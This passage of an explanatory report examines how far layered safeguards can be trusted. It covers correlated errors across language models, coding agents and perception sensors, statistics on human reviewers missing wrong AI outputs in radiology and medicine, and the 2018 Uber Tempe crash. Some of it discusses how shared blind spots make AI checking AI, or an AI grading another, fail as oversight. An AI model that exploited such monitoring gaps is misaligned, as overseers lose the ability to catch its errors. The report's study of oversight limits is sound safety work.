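| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
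| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | None |

Each version's failure rate is the same in every row, so testing one version at a time cannot distinguish the rows. The owner has to test the versions on the same demands and see where their failures overlap.

### Choosing methods that fail on different cases

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, *a*(*x*) or *b*(*x*), and the chance of a joint failure becomes

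E[*ab*] = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, one method might fail only on a tenth of the demands in one 1% group, and the other only on a tenth of those in a separate 1% group. Each method then fails on one demand in 1,000 on average, but they never fail together.

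The hospital can aim for this by choosing layers with different weaknesses. A dose-limit program compares numbers reliably but cannot read a free-text note, which a language model can read, though it may get the arithmetic wrong. A person and a machine might complement each other similarly. Buying the second model from a different company helps less. Ghanem points out that suppliers train their models on much of the same public material, so models from unrelated companies can have the same blind spots. He expects conventional analysis tools and formal proofs to differ more from a learned model, for the kinds of error they cover. His paper proposes tests of these ideas but reports no experiment.

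Self-driving cars offer a harder test of different methods, because a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, work on different physical principles. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector on the same 187,544 labelled objects. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of the objects and the LiDAR detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, 2.9% of the objects would have been missed by both, but the actual share was 5.2%. The LiDAR detector missed 28% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed.

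The LiDAR detector recovered most of the nearby objects that the other detector had missed, though fewer than multiplying the two miss rates would predict. Over all distances, both detectors missed 31% of objects, compared with the 21% expected if their misses were independent. Distance explains some of the excess, because remote objects are hard for both to detect. These figures cover individual frames and include many distant or partly hidden objects, so they do not measure the share of pedestrians that a car would fail to notice as it approached.

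### How often AI models make the same mistake

Two language models have more in common than a camera and a laser do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

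Models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Part of the trend may come from the benchmarks, because the questions strong models still get wrong are mainly the hardest ones and those with a mistaken answer key. Even so, an owner can't assume that better models will be more diverse.

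Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. This matters to the hospital because its second model flags disagreements. The pharmacist sees a flag if the two models reach different wrong orders, but sees two systems in agreement if they reach the same wrong order.

Voting also fails when most of the systems make the same mistake. In the tests reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, treat this kind of figure as an upper limit for voting,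 since no voting rule can correct an error that every version makes.

The same pattern appears in very different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. One of the three was GPT-4o, an older model. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) reports on ten kinds of network trained to classify the pixels of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. All ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all of them from two classes. This resembles Eckhardt and Lee's picture of a small group of demands that are hard for every system.

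In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common shared mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

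Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues still regard as strong evidence for N-version programming. But one very bad program produced more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting removed the isolated faults and did almost nothing about the shared ones. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs, but the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, as many as a typical faulty program on its own.

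Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

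Correlated errors can also distort error measurements. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed testing two programs by comparing their outputs and accepting any answer the programs agreed on. This method misses every mistake the programs share. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one language model marks another's answers. The marking model accepts wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrates weaker models. The hospital should therefore not use its second model to count the drafting function's errors.

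### One hundred planted errors

With pooling, unlike voting, one system's objection is enough to raise an alarm. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how much this helps by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, either altering or deleting text. He gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best single system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

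Together, the 11 systems in Litvak's results missed 7% of errors, a substantial improvement on the best single system, which missed 29%. If the systems failed independently, multiplying their miss rates would give the combined rate, which would be about one error in 6,500. Nobody would expect full independence, since some of the 11 are the same model in two settings, but the gap shows that multiplying miss rates gives a very poor estimate of how much the systems miss together.

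All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about advance registration and whether the researchers had reported everything they measured. A careful reader would ask about both. The hospital should expect similar trouble when a draft order leaves out a drug the patient needs, because nothing in the order looks wrong.

The benchmark does not measure the burden that pooling places on reviewers. The 11 systems produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and someone would have to read them all. Litvak did not check how many of the comments that matched no planted error were false alarms. In the hospital, every false flag would take up the pharmacist's time and make the next flag easier to ignore.

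It is also unknown how well the planted errors represent natural ones. Litvak's early errors were so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so he made them harder. The 71% and 93% figures therefore partly reflect the difficulty he chose. He sampled types of error evenly, although some are surely more common in real papers. An AI system judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. The benchmark is good evidence that different systems find different errors and that they all tend to overlook missing text, but neither percentage estimates performance on real papers or medication orders.

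### How far a test of independence can go

The hospital can check a modest claim about its second model. One order in 400 is harmful and gets past the dose-limit program, so about 60,000 orders, which the hospital handles in under four months, would contain about 150 such errors. Senior pharmacists would have to find these without the second model's help. If the second model had missed 30 of the 150, its conditional miss rate would be about 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 14% to 27%. This rate includes the effect of any correlation between the two models, so the hospital can use it without assuming that they fail independently.

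To estimate how much of the checker's miss rate comes from shared blind spots, Ghanem proposes dividing its miss rate on the AI's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. If the second model misses 20% of the drafting AI's harmful orders but only 10% of those pharmacists wrote for the test, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and one below 1 indicates the helpful negative covariance. The comparison is fair only if the two sets contain similar kinds of errors, because pharmacists may invent mistakes that are easier to spot. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of error and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

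A test cannot support the figure of one in 100 million, because by the rule of three it would take 300 million demands without a joint failure, which is 1,500 years of the hospital's orders. Studying only the demands on which one system has already failed would take just as long. To show that the other system still fails on only one in 10,000 of these, the testers would need 30,000 of them without a joint failure, and a system that fails once in 10,000 demands needs 300 million demands to produce 30,000 failures.

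A smaller test without joint failures can look more reassuring than it is. In a million demands, one system would fail about 100 times. If the other handled all 100 correctly, its failure rate on such demands could still be 3%, which is 300 times the rate that independence assumes. The owner could then claim that the pair fails at most about three times in a million demands. That is useful, but much weaker than the one failure in 100 million demands that independence would imply.

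Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that different systems fail independently when reliability must be very high. They also found the other arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it as an axiom. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a possibly perfect guard does not require this assumption.

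### Fewer demands on the last layer

A diverse layer can be valuable even if nobody can prove much about it. In nuclear plants, for example, a limitation system sits between the normal controls and the shutdown system. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, so the limitation system only has to reduce how often a shutdown is needed.

Suppose the reactor leaves its normal range ten times a year, and the limitation system corrects nine of these events. The shutdown system then faces one demand a year. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is one in 10,000, the plant can expect one uncontrolled event in 10,000 years. If the limitation system corrects nothing, the shutdown system faces ten demands a year, and the plant can expect one uncontrolled event in 1,000 years. Trusting the limitation system too much can therefore make this estimate too optimistic by at most a factor of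 ten, whereas multiplying the two systems' pfds could make it too optimistic by a factor of 10,000.

This calculation also depends on the shutdown system's pfd holding for the events that defeat the limitation system, which may also be the hardest ones for the shutdown system. Separate sensors and much simpler logic make that assumption easier to justify.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar hierarchy for systems with AI. The guards closest to the AI may also use AI, for example for perception. Simpler or different guards back them up, and the last guards are conventional components with strong assurance.

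The hospital's layers come in a different order. Its most strongly assured component, the dose-limit program, acts first and stops only gross errors. The second model then acts as a limitation system, reducing the harmful orders that reach the pharmacist from 500 a year to 100. The pharmacist is the last layer, and those 100 orders are the ones the second model did not flag. Before the hospital can rely on the pharmacist as a nuclear plant relies on its shutdown system, it needs evidence of how often people catch errors like these.

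## How often do human reviewers catch a wrong AI output?

The example hospital needs a pharmacist who lets through at most 2% of the harmful orders that get past the software. Experiments can test whether any reviewer can do that. Much of the evidence comes from radiology, where researchers can show many readers an image with a wrong suggestion attached, then use a biopsy or later scans to decide who was right.

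### The miss rate and two numbers that resemble it

Many studies report a reviewer's overall accuracy with AI instead of the miss rate (the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer accepts). Overall accuracy can be very high even when the miss rate is also very high.

Suppose the AI drafts 10,000 orders and 100 of them are harmful. A pharmacist who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. One who catches 40 of the 100 is right 99.4% of the time. Their miss rates are 100% and 60%. If the AI is wrong with probability *e*, the reviewer has miss rate *m* and never spoils a correct output, then

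accuracy = 1 − *em*

When *e* is small, accuracy barely depends on *m*.

Studies of the same kind of AI can therefore correctly report both benefits and harms. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts two studies that the journal *Radiology* published a week apart in July 2026. In one, AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. In the other, readers overlooked far more of the cancers that the AI had missed. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) and the large Swedish screening trial MASAI also report better overall detection with AI support. Such improvements are good reasons to use AI, but they don't tell a hospital how often its readers will miss the AI's errors.

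The other number measures how much wrong advice increases errors among readers who would have been right alone. If the pharmacist gets 30 of the 100 harmful cases wrong without a draft and 60 wrong with one, the drafts have raised the error rate by 30 percentage points. Researchers call this effect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook what it failed to flag.

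A safety argument needs the figure of 60, because the patient suffers the same harm whether the draft misled the pharmacist or the case was difficult. The figure of 30 is useful for deciding whether the pharmacist should see the draft before forming an opinion.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested category that the researchers had simulated and presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

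When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time (82.3% for the very experienced). When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 19.8% of the mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 24.8% and very experienced ones for 45.5%.

Those numbers don't show how much of the drop the wrong suggestions caused. Dratsch and colleagues report no readings of the same images without AI, so some of the drop may have occurred because the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest. The count also includes every wrong category as an error, although some neighbouring categories lead to much the same care.

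In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied an older program that placed marks, called prompts, on suspicious areas of a mammogram. They chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had failed on 20 of the cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking only the wrong area on the other 11. Twenty readers saw the cases with the prompts, and a comparison group of 19 others saw them without. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers correctly recalled the woman for more tests.

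| What the program did with the cancer | Readers with prompts | Readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Of the 20 cancers that the program missed, readers with prompts missed about 61% and readers without prompts about 43%, so most of the 61% reflects how hard the cancers were to see. Experienced judges later concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, readers with prompts still missed more, about 53% compared with 38%.

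The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. Readers with prompts also did somewhat worse on the cancers that the program had marked correctly. That difference may be due to chance, or this group may have been less inclined to recall women in general, which would exaggerate the effect of the missing prompts.

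An earlier trial of the same program, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found no significant effect of the prompts on average performance. Only about 16 of the 180 cases were cancers that the program had missed, so a large effect on those cases could easily have made little difference to the average.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI. The AI had missed 14 cancers in the set. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers (the share they recalled) was 71% alone and 39% with the AI.

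The AI also raised false alarms on 14 normal cases, but the readers still did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of these women compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal case in which the AI displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

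A general shift towards recalling fewer women could also explain the results, since it would reduce both cancer detection and false alarms. On both sets of cases, readers recalled fewer women the second time, which was always the AI-assisted reading. Because Taib and colleagues didn't vary the order, they can't fully separate such a shift from the effect of the AI. Still, it would be odd for good readers to miss nearly half the cancers they had found before just because six weeks had passed.

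### Experts who were not swayed

In some experiments, experience protected reviewers against AI errors. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one false aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst).

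The three least experienced readers were certain that nothing was wrong at these spots in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended more follow-up MRI scans for the false findings, 21 with AI compared with 9 without. The moderately experienced readers were certain in 18 ratings without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 ratings both with and without AI.

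The AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with AI. But the AI's only errors in the test were false alarms, so the test did not measure how often an expert would find an aneurysm that the AI had left unmarked. Several readers said they weren't worried about such omissions because they assumed that the makers had tuned the software to find everything.

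Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A reviewer can recognise that an output is wrong and still act on it, so a hospital should record what its reviewers do as well as what they believe.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that wrong AI estimates led junior radiology residents to make many more errors but made little difference to senior residents. Twenty residents read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Half the estimates were wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in years four and five, the figures were 90.7% and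 89.3%.

This suggests that training can protect people very well from being misled by a wrong AI output when the evidence against it is in plain view. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the report described the findings in words. A senior resident who read "4% risk" beside a description of an obvious tumour had good reason to ignore the number, but someone reading a real mammogram must first find the tumour.

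That difference may explain why the most experienced radiologists in the simulated-AI study still got more than half the cases wrong. An expert can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but has nothing to check when a cancer is unmarked. This does not explain all the results, because the simulated AI also suggested categories that were too high, and the experts resisted those suggestions better than the novices did. The aneurysm study had three very experienced readers and the other had ten senior residents, so it is too early to say which kinds of error experience protects against.

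Outside the laboratory, radiologists may even discount AI too much. In a Swedish screening trial of 54,991 women, described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, radiologists discussed each flagged mammogram before deciding whether to recall the woman. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. Among women flagged by only one radiologist, they recalled 14.2%, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists may have picked only the most obvious of the AI's flags, which would raise the cancer rate among the women recalled from that group. Even so, they did not simply follow the AI. The figures don't show how often they found cancers that the AI had not flagged.

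### When a second reader checks the first

In the studies discussed so far, the AI assisted a person who was reading the image. The hospital's pharmacist instead receives a finished draft and decides whether to accept it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this arrangement. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI read each mammogram first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. A second radiologist then confirmed, deleted or added boxes. The errors were ones the first reader had actually made.

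Four second readers reviewed 1,760 first readings, counting each breast separately. Their results, with human and AI first readers combined, were as follows.

| First reading | Number | Second reader's decision was right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 (96%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 943 (94%) |

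Reviewers can also overturn correct results, which miss rates don't count. In the third row, second readers found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed, but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found. The net gain of seven raised the share of cancers detected from 85.9% to 87.8%. The hospital's formula for the required miss rate assumes that the pharmacist never changes a correct order into a harmful one. If that sometimes happens, the hospital has to subtract those orders from the ones the pharmacist catches.

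The odds that the second reader would overturn a wrong first reading were also about twice as high when it came from the AI as when an equally wrong reading came from a human. Most of that difference came from false alarms.

The same data show why a conditional miss rate can be much higher than an ordinary one. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits (29 of 46), 46% of those about tiny ones (81 of 177) and only 21% of those about harmless lumps (9 of 42). Overall, they let through 55% of these errors. If a program first filtered out the false alarms about both kinds of calcium deposit, the second readers would face only those about lumps and would let through 79%, with no change in their skill or effort. The hospital's dose-limit program and second model filter the orders that reach the pharmacist in much the same way.

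### Doctors with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI*, reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unaltered for half the physicians and, for the other half, planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

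Other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% range of 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

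These averages include the three cases in which the second group also received good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, since the average of 90.5% and 62% is about 76%. The miss rate would then be roughly 38%. It may have been higher among physicians who read the wrong advice, because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

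Zwaan and colleagues object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A physician might do just as badly after reading the same mistake in a textbook or hearing it from a colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the wrong advice from a human source.

Studies that varied whether advice came from a person or a machine give the objection some support. Second readers of mammograms were more likely to leave a colleague's error uncorrected than an AI's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), people made their own choice in a military target identification task, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy, over-relied on the algorithm less than 702 comparable members of the public in nine countries did. How far people follow a machine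 evidently depends on who they are and what they know about it.

Zwaan's objection hardly changes the hospital's calculation, since the pharmacist still approves the wrong order, whether they trust it because it is written down or because a machine wrote it. But if Zwaan and colleagues are right, much of the problem would remain if the hospital replaced the AI with a tired junior doctor.

A more serious gap is that no group worked without AI. The trial therefore shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. A different trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cannot supply the missing baseline because its cases and marking were different. Physicians in that trial scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. The 74% is almost exactly what the physicians with planted errors scored in this trial, but the different cases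 and marking make the two scores incomparable.

### AI-written code and documents

Software teams and safety engineers often rely on a person to check AI-written text or code. Studies of such work are easily mistaken for measurements of how often people miss errors. For instance, the reviewers in Litvak's test with planted errors were AI systems, and Ron and colleagues judged AI-written programs by running them, without human code review.

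Acceptance rates alone also don't show how often reviewers catch wrong outputs. For one AI-drafted STPA analysis, nobody had established independently which entries were wrong, so the share that reviewers accepted can't show whether they rejected every wrong entry or approved several.

The trials with written medical cases are closer to document review, because the reader has to compare an AI's text with other text. However, their participants had to produce a diagnosis or choose a next step, rather than approve a long document in which one sentence was wrong.

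The rates from radiology may not carry over to code either. Programmers can run code and see it fail, but radiologists can't test a mammogram this way. However, a fault in code may be in one line out of several thousand, or the AI may have left out a necessary check. A team that relies on human review would have to measure its own reviewers before estimating how many faults they catch, by mixing known faults into ordinary AI-written changes and counting how many the reviewers stop.

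### Why planted errors can mislead in either direction

Natural AI errors are rare and hard to collect, so most researchers plant errors or gather cases the AI got wrong. This makes a study possible with a few dozen readers, but it also changes the task, which raises or lowers the miss rate.

Several of these changes make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they would be at work. In most of the studies above, between a quarter and a half of the outputs were wrong, and a reviewer who notices many errors may start to check more carefully. In the hospital, the pharmacist would see one harmful order in about 2,000. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People who know that researchers are watching may also take more care. Invented errors can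 also be crude, as some of the risk estimates for the residents probably were.

Other experimental conditions make reviewers look worse. Alberdi and colleagues deliberately collected cancers that a computer had missed, many of which were hard for anyone to detect. Researchers sometimes build up participants' trust in the AI before showing them its errors. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and the aneurysm team first showed its readers five correct AI findings. Participants usually can't order another test, phone a colleague or look up the patient's history, and no patient is harmed if they are careless.

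Readers do not always notice when the program becomes less reliable. Of the 20 readers who saw the prompts in 2004, ten filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the program had missed the usual proportion of cancers, when it had missed about twice that, so the high error rate cannot have made those four more cautious. Alberdi and colleagues also cite a comparison that found only a weak relationship between radiologists' accuracy in tests and in clinical work.

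Some researchers try to make planted errors more realistic. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible, without telling the six radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that readers in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong recommendations in around a third of cases.

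*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes a study using an AI that really was poor. The model did well on its own test images but got nine of 21 hospital examinations wrong. In the study, 94 radiographers and students looked for injuries in X-rays of arms and hands. They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. These drops are much smaller than in the mammogram studies, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer. But they were all volunteers recruited online, and each saw only three examinations.

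Sánchez treats findings from single studies and simulated reading experiments as signals that need confirmation, and concludes that they do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. This is a fair judgement of the evidence on the size of automation bias. But in an assurance case, uncertainty about how often reviewers miss wrong outputs is a reason to claim less protection from human review.

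### The measured catch rates

In the table, "caught" means the reviewer ended with the right answer, except in the aneurysm study, where it means the reader was certain there was no aneurysm. Readers who thought an aneurysm was unlikely but weren't certain would also have rejected the AI's finding, so the true catch rates in that study are probably higher.

| Task | Reviewers | Share of outputs that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs caught |
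|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms, simulated AI (Dratsch and colleagues) | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | 20% inexperienced, 25% moderately experienced, 46% very experienced |
| Finding cancers on mammograms with prompts (Alberdi and colleagues) | 20 film readers | 20 of 30 cancers | 39%; other readers without prompts, 57% |
| Finding cancers on mammograms with AI (Taib and colleagues) | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 | Missed cancers 39% (71% without AI); false alarms 39% (21% without AI) |
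| Dismissing false aneurysms (Kim and colleagues) | 9 radiologists | 10 of 20 scans | 23% inexperienced, 47% moderately experienced, 63% very experienced |
| Checking a first reading of mammograms (Sossavi and colleagues) | 4 radiologists | 446 of 1,760, by AI or human first readers | Missed cancers 38%; false alarms 49% |
| Choosing the next step from written breast reports (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 20 residents | Half | 45% early-stage, 89% advanced |
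| Diagnosing written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | 22 physicians who received planted errors | 3 of 6 | About 62%, by the rough calculation above |

A pharmacist who did as well as the advanced residents would let through about 11 of the hospital's 100 remaining harmful orders a year, when the limit is two. One who did only as well as the second readers did with missed cancers would let through about 62. Pharmacists may well be better at checking orders than radiologists are at finding hidden tumours. But showing that a miss rate is no higher than 2% takes about 150 different errors with no misses, and most of these studies contained fewer than 30, so even a perfect score in them would not have been enough.

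## How well do people supervise a machine that acts on its own?

The pharmacist, unlike someone supervising a machine that is already acting, can stop an error before it takes effect. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of work error detection, and they use the term handover for when a person takes control because the AI has failed or reached the limit of its competence. The person taking over must already know what is happening around the machine.

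Some of the most detailed evidence comes from crash investigators, who can often reconstruct to a fraction of a second what the machine and the person did. They study cases where supervision failed, so their reports explain failures much better than they show how common failures are.

### The supervisor's time budget

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The machine then needs time to respond. Supervision can prevent harm only if

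notice + understand + decide + act + machine's response < time until harm

where the clock starts at the first sign that the supervisor could have seen.

Suppose the hospital lets an AI adjust a sedative drip by itself while a nurse looks in once an hour. A wrong setting harms the patient after 20 minutes, and the nurse needs five minutes to understand the problem and correct it. The nurse must therefore arrive within 15 minutes of the error. If errors can start at any moment, that happens a quarter of the time:

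(20 − 5) / 60 = 25%

Even a nurse who notices every problem present during a check would miss 75% of problems because of the time between checks. Checking every 15 minutes would reduce the miss rate to zero. The hospital can calculate these rates before it studies the nurse's performance, and training won't change them.

For a driver, the interval between checks is the time between looks at the road, and the whole budget may be a few seconds.

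### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving at about 44 miles per hour, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The table follows the reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

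| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object, and assumes she is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
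| 1.5 | Returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", directly ahead; detects an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

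Uber deliberately suppressed braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and never just to soften the impact. The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, which was longer than the time left when the system detected the emergency.

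Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

That left the operator to stop the car. It came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the pedestrian, and an attentive driver would normally have been able to see her from then on. The NTSB calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. This limit seems slightly cautious, because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed. Calculating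 from the distance instead gives about 2.6 seconds. By either estimate, an attentive driver probably had enough time to stop, though not much.

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late to help. About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. One takeover does not reliably measure her reaction time, but it took far longer than the 0.2 seconds this alarm gave her.

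### One operator and a rule against phones

Uber required its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. While the car was moving, this operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

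The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to pay too little attention to an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. Little in her employment record would have warned the company. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award.

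Uber had evidence about its operators as a group. Cameras filmed them, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had mainly logged events on a laptop, but could also have spotted a hazard or told a colleague to put the phone away.

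An attentive operator would probably have saved the pedestrian, so Uber's plan could have worked. But a safety argument for that plan needs evidence of how often operators are attentive. Uber's rule about what operators should do did not provide that evidence, though the company could have collected it with the cameras it had.

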